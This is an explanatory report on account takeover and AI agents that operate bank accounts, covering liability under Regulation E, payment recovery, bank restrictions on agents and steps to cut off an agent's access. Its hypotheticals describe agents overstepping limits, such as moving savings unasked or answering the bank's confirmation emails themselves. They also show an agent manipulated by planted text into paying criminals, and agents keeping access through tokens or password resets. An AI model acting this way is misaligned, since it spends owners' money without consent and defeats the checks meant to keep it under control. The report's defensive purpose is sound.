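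Even in the simulation, the system was worse at catching small fraudulent payments. In the final test, it approved 35% of fraudulent transactions, which made up 17% of the total value of the fraud. The average payment it missed was therefore about two-fifths the size of the average one it caught.

### Would a bank be allowed to hold the payment?

The UK power to delay payments fits the case of a manipulated agent reasonably well, because the outsider who planted the manipulative text is a dishonest person other than the payer. But the power doesn't cover unauthorized payments, so the bank would still have to decide whether the payer had authorized the payment.

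An overreaching agent is a worse fit, because moving the owner's savings to get a better interest rate may involve no fraud or dishonesty by any person. An agent that pays the wrong plumber has only made a mistake. In these cases a UK bank might use a different rule in the same regulations, which allows its contract with the customer to let it block a payment instrument if it reasonably suspects unauthorized use. That could help with overreach, but less clearly with a mistake in a payment the owner asked for.

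A UK bank also can't simply hold every payment that comes through an agent. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to treat orders from payment initiation services (licensed firms that start payments from customers' accounts) like orders from the customers themselves, unless the bank has objective, documented reasons to treat them differently. An agent provider with such a license could reasonably complain if a bank delayed all its payments.

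US state laws on exploitation have a similar gap, because they assume that somebody is exploiting the customer. But a US bank has the right to decline a wire whether or not anyone has been dishonest, and its account terms don't have to require dishonesty either. A US bank may therefore have more freedom than a UK bank to stop an overreaching or mistaken agent, provided it notices the payment.

### When the money goes to an honest merchant

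Suspending online access works in all the agent cases, because an agent can't log in with a canceled password, whatever it was trying to do. In the running example, a suspension on Friday would have stopped Saturday's $1,000 payment, unless the agent had already scheduled it or had another way into the account.

Recovery depends much more on who received the money. The table shows how the existing rules would probably apply.

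| Payment type | Manipulated agent pays a criminal | Overreaching agent buys from an honest merchant | Mistaken agent pays the wrong plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The owner can dispute the charge | The merchant can contest a dispute with proof of delivery | The owner can dispute the charge, especially if the plumber did no work |
| ACH payment sent from the account | The bank can request a return if money remains | A reversal doesn't fit, because the payment had the intended recipient and amount | A reversal seems to fit, within five banking days |
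| Wire | The bank can try a recall and a freeze | The merchant has a strong claim to keep the money | The recipient's bank may agree to cancel |
| Instant payment | Recovery is unlikely once the criminal moves the money | The owner needs the merchant's cooperation | The owner needs the recipient's cooperation |

If a criminal manipulates an agent into sending money, the bank has the same recovery problem as when a thief takes over the account. The money is in a criminal's account or moving through money mules, so a quick freeze is just as useful. But an owner who can still log in may notice the theft later than one who has been locked out.

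If an agent pays an honest merchant, there is no criminal account to freeze. The owner's bank would have little reason to sign a hold harmless letter, because the merchant took payment, shipped the goods and might well have a right to the money. The most practical remedy is often an ordinary refund, which would probably work for the woman whose agent bought a swimsuit. A refund won't help much if the agent bought something the owner can't return, such as a nonrefundable flight.

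Some overreach is easier to undo. If the agent moved savings into a new account in the owner's name, the owner can move them back without the bank having to recover anything, but may pay a fee or lose interest.

Mistaken payments may be the easiest case legally, since the ACH and wire rules already deal with payments to the wrong recipient. Recovery still depends on the owner noticing within days and the recipient not having spent the money.

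### A confirmation that the agent can't answer

If a bank emails the owner to ask whether a $2,000 payment is genuine, and the owner's agent manages the inbox, the agent may reply "yes" simply because it made the payment and needs the confirmation to finish its task. That reply would defeat the check without the agent stealing anything or imitating the customer as a criminal would.

The Federal Reserve's guide to defenses by channel describes a similar failure with a human thief. A bank employee receives an email ordering new checks. The tone is odd and the customer has never ordered checks, but the employee approves the request because the email comes from the address on file. An agent with access to the owner's mailbox would pass the same test.

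The people the Vermont regulator consulted raised a related problem with powers of attorney, which let one person manage another's affairs. A bank that suspects exploitation and notifies the person holding the power may be alerting the exploiter. A UK bank that delays a payment must notify the payer in the way they agreed on, and the agent may be reading those messages too.

A confirmation channel therefore has to be one the agent can't operate. A text message isn't enough if the owner's texts appear on the computer the agent controls. A phone call is better unless the owner lets an agent answer calls. Fingerprint approval on a separate phone would be safer, as would a small security device with a button that a person has to press. The owner would also have to keep the agent from changing these arrangements. The Federal Reserve already recommends extra checks when someone changes an account's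 contact details, and a bank could refuse to replace the confirmation device without speaking to the owner or seeing identification.

Separation alone doesn't stop an owner from giving away a one-time code. Blake typed his into a fake bank page, and an owner could just as easily read one aloud to an agent that says it needs the code to pay the electric bill. The confirmation should instead show the amount and payee, and be valid only for that payment. EU and UK rules already require many online payments to use a code tied to a specific amount and payee. The bank should also treat no reply as a refusal, at least for large payments to new payees.

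These measures would help most against overreach, because an owner who gets a message about moving $20,000 of savings will probably know that they didn't ask for it. The measures would also catch some mistakes, although the owner may not notice that a payment is going to the wrong plumber if the two plumbers have similar names.

A manipulated agent is harder to stop because the owner may also approve the payment. If an invoice contains a false account number and the agent reports that the invoice is correct, the bank's message will show the amount the owner expects. The bank can help by checking whether the name on the receiving account matches the supplier's and by warning that the account is new. The owner then has to contact the supplier without relying on the agent or the contact details on the invoice.

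A second approver doesn't necessarily help. The FBI describes thieves who get past a company's two-person approval rule by persuading the second employee to use the same fake website as the first. Similarly, two employees who rely on one agent's summary of an invoice could make the same mistake.

Banks also have to limit how often they ask customers about payments. In Ogunsusi's final test of 259,335 payments, the system sent only 1.03% of legitimate payments for review or rejected them. But because legitimate payments were far more common than fraudulent ones, they still made up nearly three-quarters of the payments it stopped. An owner who gets mostly false alarms may start approving payments without reading the alerts, or ask the agent to handle them.

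## How does the owner get control back when the agent still has the keys?

Suspending online access locks out both the owner and the intruder, so the bank then has to restore the owner's access without restoring the intruder's. Banks have an established way to do this after a theft, but it works less well against an agent because the owner may have connected the agent to an email account and other services that the bank doesn't know about.

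### How a bank restores an account

The bank first has to make sure it is dealing with the owner. It can't text a security code to the phone number on file if the thief has replaced that number, as happened to Mona. The bank could instead call a number Mona gave it before the takeover, ask her to bring identification to a branch, or compare a live video of her face with her passport photo.

A digital identity can make this check easier. Daly reported in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (2026) that Singapore has Singpass, and Sweden and Norway have BankIDs. EU countries must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, although the European Commission doubts that all of them will meet the deadline. In the US, a few states offer driver's licenses on phones. "Most people don't know what to do with them," said Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets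 authentication standards.

Bank staff then try to find out how the intruder got in. According to the Federal Reserve, if the intruder used online banking, staff go through the devices that have used the account and ask the customer which ones are legitimate. The customer's devices may also be unsafe. If software on Mona's laptop were recording her keystrokes, it would capture her new password too. *Digital Banking Suspected Fraud Procedures*, a 2024 help page for bank staff, tells them to restore takeover victims' online access once their devices are clean.

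The bank should also end all open sessions. A session is the period during which a bank's website treats a browser as logged in, and on some systems it can continue after the password changes. Once the sessions are closed, the bank can safely replace the password and any other credentials the thief may have seen.

Sometimes the bank closes the account and opens a new one. This makes sense if the thief knows the account number, because the thief can use it to try to withdraw money through the ACH network without logging in. But the owner then has to give the new number to an employer, a mortgage lender, utilities and anyone else who pays into the account or collects from it. The owner may forget an annual insurance payment until it fails months later.

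Both the bank and the owner need to watch the account afterwards. The Federal Reserve warns that criminals may use the personal data they saw during a takeover to commit identity theft.

The Federal Reserve describes this work as often manual and potentially more complex than the response to other frauds, but it doesn't estimate how much of the owner's time or money it takes. The time probably varies a lot, since an owner with identification may get a new password the same day, while redirecting a salary can take a full pay cycle if the employer has already prepared the next payroll. According to the Federal Reserve's *Why Account Takeover Fraud Is So Damaging*, a business may be unable to pay its employees or suppliers in the meantime. In one industry study that the Federal Reserve cites, 42% of takeover victims closed their accounts at the institution where the fraud happened. The figure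 doesn't separate customers who left because of the theft from those who left because of how the bank handled it.

### Why a new password may not remove an agent

The bank usually still has the right phone number for the owner of a misbehaving agent, which makes it easier for the owner to prove who they are. But the bank may find it harder to be sure it isn't talking to the agent. An agent that has read the owner's statements and email can answer questions about recent payments or a previous address, so the bank needs a check that depends on the owner's face, a physical document or a separate device.

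A new account number wouldn't help much by itself either, because an agent that can still log in will see the new number.

If the owner in the running example changes the bank password on Friday, right after reporting the problem, the agent could still make Saturday's $1,000 payment in several ways.

The agent may have a token as well as the password. A token lets an app use the account without the password, so it may keep working after the password changes. Many systems use an access token, which opens the account and typically expires within minutes or hours, and a longer-lasting refresh token, which the app uses to get new access tokens. Canceling the refresh token stops the agent from getting more access tokens, but the one it already has may work until it expires, unless the bank checks every request against a list of canceled tokens. If the access token lasts an hour, an owner who cancels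 the agent's access at 2:00 could remain exposed until 3:00.

The agent may also be able to read the email account that receives password reset links, so it could request a reset, open the link and choose a new password. If it has a bill to pay and the bank rejects its password, a reset may look like an ordinary way to finish the task. Requiring a confirmation that the agent can't provide would stop the reset.

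Some products already combine email and finances. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) describes Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Meta said it could send email and book travel, and users can connect financial accounts through Plaid to get advice on their balances and investments. That connection shares information without giving Muse a bank password, but a user who shared one anyway would have the same agent working with both their email and their bank.

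The owner may also give the agent the new password, for example if the agent reports that it can't log in and the electric bill is due on Monday. The owner might even do it without noticing, if the browser saves the new password and the agent uses that browser.

The agent may not need to log in at all on Saturday if it scheduled the payment earlier in the week.

### A safe order of steps

The owner should call the bank straight away and ask it to suspend online access and cancel pending payments. The suspension protects the money while the owner deals with the agent. The new bank password should come later, once the agent has no way to get it:

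1. Stop the agent at its provider, including any scheduled tasks. Keep the conversation history and activity log, since they may show what the agent had permission to do.
2. Revoke the agent's tokens at the bank, at companies such as Plaid, and at every other service it could use.
3. Secure the email account from a device the agent can't control. Change the password, end open sessions, and remove any forwarding rules or recovery addresses the owner doesn't recognize.
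4. Reset the bank login from the same device, and ask the bank to end all sessions. Keep the new password out of any browser or password manager the agent can use.
5. Delete any payees, scheduled payments and linked accounts that the agent added, and turn on alerts for new ones.

If the owner revokes the tokens while the agent is still running, the agent may ask for new ones or find another way to finish its task. Stopping the agent isn't enough either, because a token may remain valid after the provider's software stops using it, and anyone who copied the token could still use it. The owner secures the email account before the bank login because whoever controls the email may be able to undo the bank reset.

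The owner of an agent may be able to have its provider switch it off, which the victim of a thief can't do. This advantage is smaller when the agent runs on the owner's own computer, because there may be no provider to call. In that case, the owner has to stop the program and make sure it doesn't start again when the computer restarts.

A manipulated agent may also have sent the password to an outsider. The owner then has to deal with a thief as well as the agent, and the bank should follow its full takeover procedure, perhaps including a new account number.

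### When the agent runs part of a business

A firm's agent may control much more than a bank login. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to order stock and pay suppliers. The agent works in the same cloud account that hosts the shop's website. It has several API keys, which are secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to other programs. One key sends bank payments, another charges customers' cards, and a third runs payroll.

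The agent then pays a supplier that doesn't exist. If the shop revokes every key at once, the agent can't use them to move more money, but the website will stop taking orders if it uses the same card-payment key. Employees might also be paid late. If the shop shuts down the whole cloud account, the website goes offline.

The shop should revoke the bank payment key immediately, because that key can do the most damage and staff can make urgent payments by hand for a few days. The card key needs more care, so the shop can create a new key, switch the website to it, and then cancel the old one. That may be quick if the shop knows which programs use the key, but finding out could take days if nobody kept a list. While staff check, the shop can block the agent's software from reaching the card company.

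The cloud account may be the hardest part to clean up. An agent with administrator rights could have created users, keys or scheduled programs that may keep working after the shop cancels the agent's original access. Somebody therefore has to search the account's logs for everything the agent created, using an administrator login that the agent never had.

Firms can avoid much of this trouble by giving each program its own key, so that canceling the agent's key stops only the agent. According to American Banker, Chris Ward of Truist said that corporate treasury systems, which large firms use to manage their cash, already give software limited and logged authority to move money. After an incident, logs can also show which payments to question. J.P. Morgan describes knowing why a payment was made, and under what policy, as a foundation for payments by agents.

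### Should the agent be allowed back?

To restore the owner's access, the bank has to verify the owner's identity. Whether to let the agent back in is a separate decision, which the bank never faces with a thief. The bank could give the owner a new login on the day of the incident and keep the agent out for months.

According to American Banker, Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, said a bank needs to confirm four things: that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. The bank needs only the first check to let the owner back in.

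The fix needed before the agent returns depends on what went wrong. If an outsider manipulated the agent, the provider needs to fix the weakness, and the planted text must not remain in the agent's files or memory. If the agent overreached, it needs a limit it can't get around, such as an account with no access to the savings, because clear instructions reduce overreach but don't reliably prevent it. If the agent paid the wrong plumber, a list of approved payees may be enough.

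The IMF discusses safeguards for agent payments, including limits built into the payment system, records of what each agent did, and different levels of human approval.

A decision to readmit an agent can also go out of date. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a technology governance and auditing association for professionals, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls when it updates the model, connects a new tool, changes the agent's prompt or gives it a broader mandate. He would match the depth of the review to the risk. A consumer may struggle to follow this advice because the provider can update the model without the consumer noticing.

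### Why large banks are keeping agents out

By October 2026, several of the largest US banks had decided not to let outside agents operate customer accounts at all.

JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks some services that use customers' credentials to let agents move money, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). He called this use of credentials insecure. JPMorgan is working on a safer way to give agents access.

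Citi does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorize. It also wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) describes both banks' policies. Daly also lists Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among the banks that restrict or block outside agents.

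These policies work only if the bank notices the agent. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank refuses access "when we detect" an outside agent using a customer's credentials. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said he gets a daily report on blocked agents and that there aren't many, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). He thinks few people use agents this way. But the number would also be low if Schwab's systems missed most agents.

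The banks' main argument is that they can't reliably tell whether a customer authorized what an agent is doing. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents," and Bank of America worries that customers may be unable to trace money an agent has moved. Shikiar supports the restrictions until agents can carry verifiable credentials showing who they act for and what they may do. His organization is helping to develop such credentials, so he has an interest in banks requiring them, but the security problem is real. When a ban on shared passwords works, it also makes recovery simpler, because the agent has one less way to get back into the account.

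Critics point out that the restrictions also protect the banks' cheap deposits. An agent could move a household's spare cash to an account paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo says that paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual earnings. The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) makes a similar point about the UK, where the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts.

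The $47 billion figure probably overstates the cost, because customers need to keep some of this money for everyday payments. But even a much smaller loss would give the banks a strong reason to keep agents out. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits elsewhere.

Both motives can be genuine, and the current restrictions serve both. They will be easier to tell apart once banks can identify agents. A bank could then let an agent prepare a transfer to a better savings account and have the owner approve it on a separate device. A bank that still refused would struggle to justify this on security grounds alone.

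### Read-only access and separate accounts

Citi still allows customers to grant read-only access to certain open banking providers, which connect bank accounts to other companies' apps. An agent with read-only access could notice that the owner's savings earn 0.1% and recommend a better account, but the owner would have to make the transfer. If something goes wrong, the owner can revoke one token without changing the bank password.

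Read-only access doesn't help a customer who wants an agent to pay the bills, and that customer may go back to sharing a password. It can also reveal a great deal, and revoking the token can't erase what the agent has already seen or passed on.

Robinhood lets agents do more. In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) said that an agent can trade only with money the customer puts in a separate account. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. The agent can look up prices and place or cancel orders, but the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* do not include withdrawals or transfers. Finder, a financial comparison site, reports that agents can now also trade options and cryptocurrency but can't transfer cryptocurrency out.

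The separation limits an agent's trading more than its access to information. An agent connected for trading can read the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

Outsiders could still take the customer's money when withdrawals are blocked. A criminal who owned a rarely traded stock could manipulate agents into buying it, then sell once their buying had raised the price. The customer's money would leave through an ordinary trade. The customer could lose everything in the separate account, and under Robinhood's terms the customer bears that risk.

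Requiring approval for each trade reduces this danger. Hong reported that the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but the customer must approve them and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals as on by default, but the agent can trade without confirmation if the customer tells it not to ask for approval.

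The more separate the agent's access is, the less the owner has to replace after an incident.

| Agent's access | How to remove the agent | What else the owner may have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bank password | Stop the agent, secure the email account, reset the login and end all sessions | Other devices and apps that use the login; salary and bills if the account number changes |
| Read-only token | Revoke the token | Other services, if the agent leaked information |
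| Virtual card for the agent | Delete the card | Subscriptions that charge the card |
| Separate trading account | Disconnect the agent | Open orders and unwanted investments |

### Planning for the day after

Mills reported that banks are also doing "day after" planning in case these defenses fail, so that they can quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access after a serious incident. Her sources gave no details of the plans.

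A thief usually has to get into each account separately, but thousands of people may use the same agent, and one faulty update could make it misbehave in all their accounts on the same day. If restoring access took an hour of staff time per customer, a bank with 10,000 affected customers would need 250 people working a 40-hour week. Many of those customers would be waiting to pay bills.

The bank could respond much faster if each agent had its own token, because it could revoke all of one provider's tokens within minutes without disabling customers' own logins. Athinathan's proposal to route agents through a controlled "choke point" would give banks a place to do this. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard that would let a personal agent identify itself to the companies it deals with, which could help banks find which connections to cut.

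If customers had shared their passwords with the agent, the bank would first have to work out who they were. Some would call, but others might not yet know anything was wrong. The bank might have to suspend online access for a large group of customers while it checked, including many who had never used an agent.

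## Who bears the loss when a thief empties a consumer's account?

If a thief steals a US consumer's bank login and the consumer reports it within two business days of finding out, the consumer usually loses no more than $50. After that the limit rises to $500. If the consumer still hasn't reported it 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first theft, there is no limit on losses from thefts after that point. The bank bears the rest of the loss unless it can recover the money.

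These limits come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and from Regulation E, which contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible for the regulation. The rules cover accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so business accounts fall under a different law. They apply to debit cards, ACH payments, payment apps and most other electronic transfers, but courts disagree about whether they cover wire transfers.

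### What counts as an unauthorized transfer?

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. Jason's transfer of $8,700 from Mona's account meets this definition because he started it without her permission and sent the money to himself.

The first condition excludes authorized push payment scams. If Jane had persuaded Blake to send her the money himself, his bank would probably not have had to refund him.

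A thief with the right password may look like the customer to the bank's computers, but the password doesn't give the thief actual authority.

The condition about benefit rarely matters when a thief sends money to a stranger. It could matter if a roommate secretly logged in to the account and paid the owner's overdue electric bill. The owner never agreed to the payment but owes the electric company less because of it.

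Regulation E's definition also excludes some transfers that would otherwise qualify. It leaves out transfers made with fraudulent intent by the consumer or an accomplice, so a consumer can't have a friend empty the account and then claim the money back. It also leaves out transfers by the bank's own employees and, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them, transfers by anyone the consumer furnished with an access device. An access device is a card, code or other means of starting a transfer, such as a bank login.

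Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer whom a criminal tricks into sharing login details has not furnished an access device, and any transfer the criminal makes with those details is unauthorized. Blake therefore did not furnish his password and one-time code to Jane by typing them into a fake bank page, though a bank might argue that he did. The FAQs give the example of a caller who pretends to work for the consumer's bank and talks the consumer into reading out a confirmation code.

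This guidance is a compliance aid, not a regulation, but it follows the official commentary on Regulation E. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it got the access device through fraud or robbery. Even a withdrawal that the consumer makes at a cash machine is unauthorized if a robber forces the consumer to make it.

A transfer can be unauthorized even if the thief never deceives the consumer directly. The CFPB describes a consumer who gives account details to an employer for direct deposit, after which a hacker steals them from the employer's computers and sends money out of the account. The transfer is unauthorized because the consumer shared the details only with the employer and gave the hacker no authority to use them.

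### How much can the owner lose?

The owner's share of the loss depends mostly on how quickly they report the theft. Kenneth Benton, a regulations specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sets out the three tiers of liability. According to Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, they work as follows:

- If the owner tells the bank within two business days of learning that a thief has the access device, the owner owes $50 or the amount stolen before the report, whichever is less.
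- If the owner takes longer, but reports within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer, the limit is $500. The owner owes up to $50 for transfers during the first two business days, plus any later transfers before the report that the bank can prove a timely report would have prevented.
- If the owner reports later still, the first two tiers continue to apply to transfers up to the end of the 60 days. The owner also owes the full amount of any transfer after the 60 days and before the report, again only if the bank proves that a report within the 60 days would have prevented it.

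In the running example, the owner finds out on Monday that someone else has the password. The day of discovery doesn't count, so the first tier lasts until the end of Wednesday, the second business day. The owner calls the bank on Friday, too late for the $50 limit but well within the second tier.

| Day | What happens | What the owner owes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The owner learns of the theft | – |
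| Tuesday | $2,000 leaves the account | $50 |
| Wednesday | The two business days end | – |
| Thursday | $1,500 leaves the account | $450, because $50 + $1,500 exceeds the $500 limit |
| Friday | The owner tells the bank | – |
| Saturday | $1,000 leaves the account | $0 |
| Total | $4,500 leaves the account | $500 |

The bank therefore bears $4,000. If the owner had called on Wednesday, they would have owed only $50, even if the thief had still taken the money on Thursday and Saturday.

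To charge the owner $500, the bank must prove that a call by Wednesday would have stopped Thursday's payment. This is easy to prove in Benton's worked examples, where the bank freezes an account as soon as it hears of a theft. It is harder in the running example, because $1,000 left the account on Saturday, the day after the owner called. The owner could reasonably ask why a call on Wednesday would have worked any better. If the bank has no good answer, the owner owes $50.

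The order of the thefts can matter as much as their size. Benton compares two consumers who each lose $700 and report a stolen debit card two days late. One loses $100 in the first two business days and $600 afterwards, and owes $500. The other loses $600 in that period and $100 afterwards, and owes $150. The second consumer owes less because reporting on time would have prevented only $100 of the loss.

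A long delay in reporting can cost the consumer much more. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* (Sonbuchner, 2025) gives the example of a man who notices on January 1 that his card is missing. A thief takes $400 on January 2 and $600 on January 6, and on February 5 the bank sends a statement showing both thefts. The thief takes another $800 on April 10, and the man calls the bank on April 30. He bears $50 of the first theft, $450 of the second and all of the third, a total of $1,300. The bank must reimburse the other $500.

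The time limit for the first tier starts when the owner learns of the theft, so Mona's started when she couldn't log in, not when the retailer leaked her password. If she called her bank that day, she would owe at most $50 of the $8,700, assuming Regulation E covers the type of transfer Jason used. It is less clear when the time limit would have started if the retailer had warned her about the leak. She would have learned that someone had her shopping password, but perhaps not that it also opened her bank account.

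Even if the owner hasn't reported anything, a bank has constructive notice under Regulation E once it learns of circumstances that support a reasonable belief that an unauthorized transfer has happened or may happen. If the bank in the running example had concluded on Tuesday night that a thief was probably using the account, the owner could argue that they weren't liable for Thursday's payment because it came after notice. The bank must also give the owner extra time to report if something like a hospital stay or a long trip kept them from doing so.

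### When the thief doesn't need a login

The $50 and $500 tiers don't apply if the thief never uses an access device, as when someone pulls money out through the ACH network with only an account number. The owner owes nothing for unauthorized transfers made up to 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows one. The owner can owe the full amount of later transfers made before they notify the bank, if the bank proves that a timely report would have prevented them.

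In Benton's example, someone takes $200 from an account on March 15, and the bank sends the statement on April 2. Another $400 is stolen on June 2, 61 days after the statement, and the consumer reports both thefts on June 3. The consumer is liable for the $400 but not the $200.

A consumer who reads their bank statements promptly could therefore lose nothing from the same $4,500 theft if the thief used an account number, but up to $500 if the thief used a password. This may be because people can notice a missing card, and sometimes a stolen password, before the thief uses it, but can't notice that a stranger has learned their account number.

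### Carelessness and contracts

Many thefts begin with a mistake by the owner. Mona used the same password for her bank and a shopping site that leaked it, and Blake trusted a text message. Neither mistake raises the amount they owe. The official commentary on Regulation E bars a bank from using a consumer's negligence to impose liability beyond the normal limits, even if the consumer wrote a PIN on the card.

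This rule gives account owners less reason to be careful than one that made careless owners pay more, but it prevents long arguments about how careful an ordinary person should have been. Owners still have a reason to act quickly, since they choose when to call the bank, and the bank has a reason to make theft harder because it bears most of the loss.

A bank can't use its account agreement to avoid these limits. The Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, and Regulation E forbids agreements that raise the consumer's liability. But an agreement can lower that liability. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard generally promise that consumers will pay nothing for unauthorized debit card purchases, with some exceptions. If a bank writes that promise into its account terms, it can't charge the consumer even $50 for a purchase the promise covers.

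Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, updated in November 2026, shows why the ban on waivers matters. The customer accepts responsibility for "all funds transfer requests issued in my name, whether or not authorized," if Citibank acted in good faith and followed the agreement. The clause applies only as far as the law permits, which excludes transfers that Regulation E covers. If it did apply to Mona, she would have to pay the whole $8,700. The clause could matter much more for a transfer outside Regulation E.

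Before a bank can make a consumer bear any of the loss, it must also have told them about the liability limits, how to report a theft and which days count as business days. If the thief used an access device, the consumer must have accepted that device, for example by requesting and receiving it, and the bank must have provided a way to identify its user.

### How does the bank investigate?

Regulation E gives the owner a right to an investigation with deadlines. Benton (2025) describes the process in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*. It starts when the owner calls or writes to the bank. The owner has to give enough information for the bank to identify the account, explain why they think something is wrong and, as far as possible, give the type, date and amount of the transfer. They have to do this within 60 days of the date the bank sends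 the first statement showing the transfer.

The bank must start investigating promptly and normally has ten business days to decide. It can take up to 45 calendar days from the owner's report if it first gives provisional credit, which is money it puts back in the account while it investigates. The credit must cover the disputed amount and any interest, although the bank may hold back up to $50 if it has a reasonable basis to believe that a theft occurred. The bank must tell the owner about the credit within two business days and let them spend it.

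The bank's 45 days to investigate become 90 if the transfer started outside the US (as it can when a thief logs in from abroad), involved a debit card purchase, or took place within 30 days of the first deposit into a new account. For new accounts, the bank also has 20 business days instead of 10 before it must give provisional credit.

In the running example, the owner calls on a Friday. Barring holidays, the bank has two weeks to decide or give provisional credit. If the owner has also reported Saturday's payment, the credit would be at least $4,450. The bank could then investigate for another month or so. If it proves that the owner owes $500, it could presumably take $450 back. But the owner might have to manage without the money for the first two weeks, which is hard if the rent is due.

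The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. If it can't, it must treat the transfer as unauthorized and reimburse the owner, minus whatever the owner owes under the liability limits. This burden matters in an account takeover because the thief normally logs in with the right password. If Jason stole Mona's password and used it, the bank's records would show that the correct password was entered, so that record alone doesn't prove Mona authorized the transfer.

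The bank therefore can't look only at the payment instruction if other records about the account could help settle the claim. It may need to check the account's recent history, the recipient's location relative to the customer's home, and any useful records held by its contractors. In 2019, the CFPB found that a financial institution had failed to investigate reasonably when it rejected claims just because the customers had dealt with the same merchant before.

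The burden of proof can also help dishonest customers. In first-party fraud, an account owner falsely claims that a genuine payment was unauthorized. The law doesn't protect that owner, but the bank has to find evidence of the lie. The bank may have a good case if the payment was made from the owner's phone at home, but it has to pay if the evidence fits theft and a false claim equally well.

The bank must report the result within three business days of finishing its investigation. If it finds an error, it has one business day to correct it. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and offer the documents it relied on. If it takes back provisional credit, it must normally keep honoring the owner's checks and preauthorized payments for five business days, without overdraft fees, if the credit would have covered them.

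Sonbuchner notes that once a bank has decided in a customer's favor and told them that a provisional credit is permanent, it usually can't take the money back, even if it later learns that the customer authorized the payment.

### Do banks follow these rules?

Many banks get parts of the process wrong. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Violations in 2024* lists Regulation E violations among those Federal Reserve examiners cited most often in that year's consumer compliance examinations. Some banks waited for a letter before investigating, even though the customer had already phoned. Others failed to give provisional credit on time or gave credit that the customer couldn't fully use.

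Some customers whose claims were denied received letters that said little more than "no error." These letters often came from inadequate templates in the banks' dispute-tracking software. Examiners traced many other violations to poor staff training or weak supervision of outside contractors.

Sonbuchner, a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, writes that some banks wrongly believe a customer who reports a theft after the 60 days loses all protection. After the 60 days, a bank no longer has to follow the investigation procedure for the old transfers, but it still has to apply the liability limits to them. A bank that made this mistake with the man whose card went missing on January 1 would keep the $500 it owed him.

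Other banks won't investigate until the customer visits a branch, files a police report, signs a notarized statement or tries to settle the matter with the merchant. Regulation E prohibits banks from requiring any of these steps first. Each step takes time, and some customers may give up.

These findings come from banks that examiners checked, and they don't show what share of theft victims wrongly lose money. They do suggest that customers shouldn't assume a rejection is correct. A customer whose claim is rejected can ask for the documents the bank relied on, and can sue if the bank broke the rules.

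### Does the law cover wires?

Bank wires may be the largest gap in these protections. In January 2024, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank over its treatment of customers who lost money when thieves got into their online accounts. The thieves often moved a customer's savings into a single account and then wired the total to another bank.

According to the complaint, Citibank locked victims' accounts and told the victims to go to a branch, which gave the thieves hours or days to move the money. Victims then had to sign a notarized statement before Citibank would investigate. The complaint also alleges that Citibank used details from these statements to reject claims and sent one- or two-sentence form letters. The courts haven't decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, and if Regulation E applies, Citibank imposed some of the conditions that Sonbuchner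 lists as violations.

Citibank's main defense is that Regulation E doesn't apply. The Act excludes transfers a bank makes for a consumer through a service, such as the Federal Reserve's wire network Fedwire, that moves funds between banks and isn't designed mainly for consumers. Banks have long taken this to mean that Article 4A, the state law on wires, covers a consumer's wire from beginning to end.

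New York argues that an online wire has several parts. The bank takes money out of the customer's account on the customer's order, the bank sends money to another bank, and that bank pays the recipient. On this view, the Act excludes only the transfer between the banks, so when a thief orders a wire, the withdrawal from the victim's account is still an unauthorized transfer under Regulation E.

Judge Paul Oetken of the federal district court in Manhattan accepted this argument in January 2025, although he dismissed some of New York's other claims. Oetken pointed out in his *Opinion and Order* (2025) that the exclusion covers a "transfer," not a "wire transfer." Because the same sentence later uses "transfers" for movements of money within a wire network, he gave the word that narrower meaning. He also reasoned that Congress meant to protect consumers from sophisticated frauds and that banks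 are better able to bear the risk, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams* (2025).

Citibank appealed. The law firm Adams and Reese sets out the bank's arguments in *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* The strongest is that New York's reading makes the exclusion redundant. The Act covers only transfers to or from consumers' accounts, so it would not have covered a transfer between two banks anyway. Congress sometimes excludes things just to avoid doubt, but courts usually prefer a reading that gives every provision some effect.

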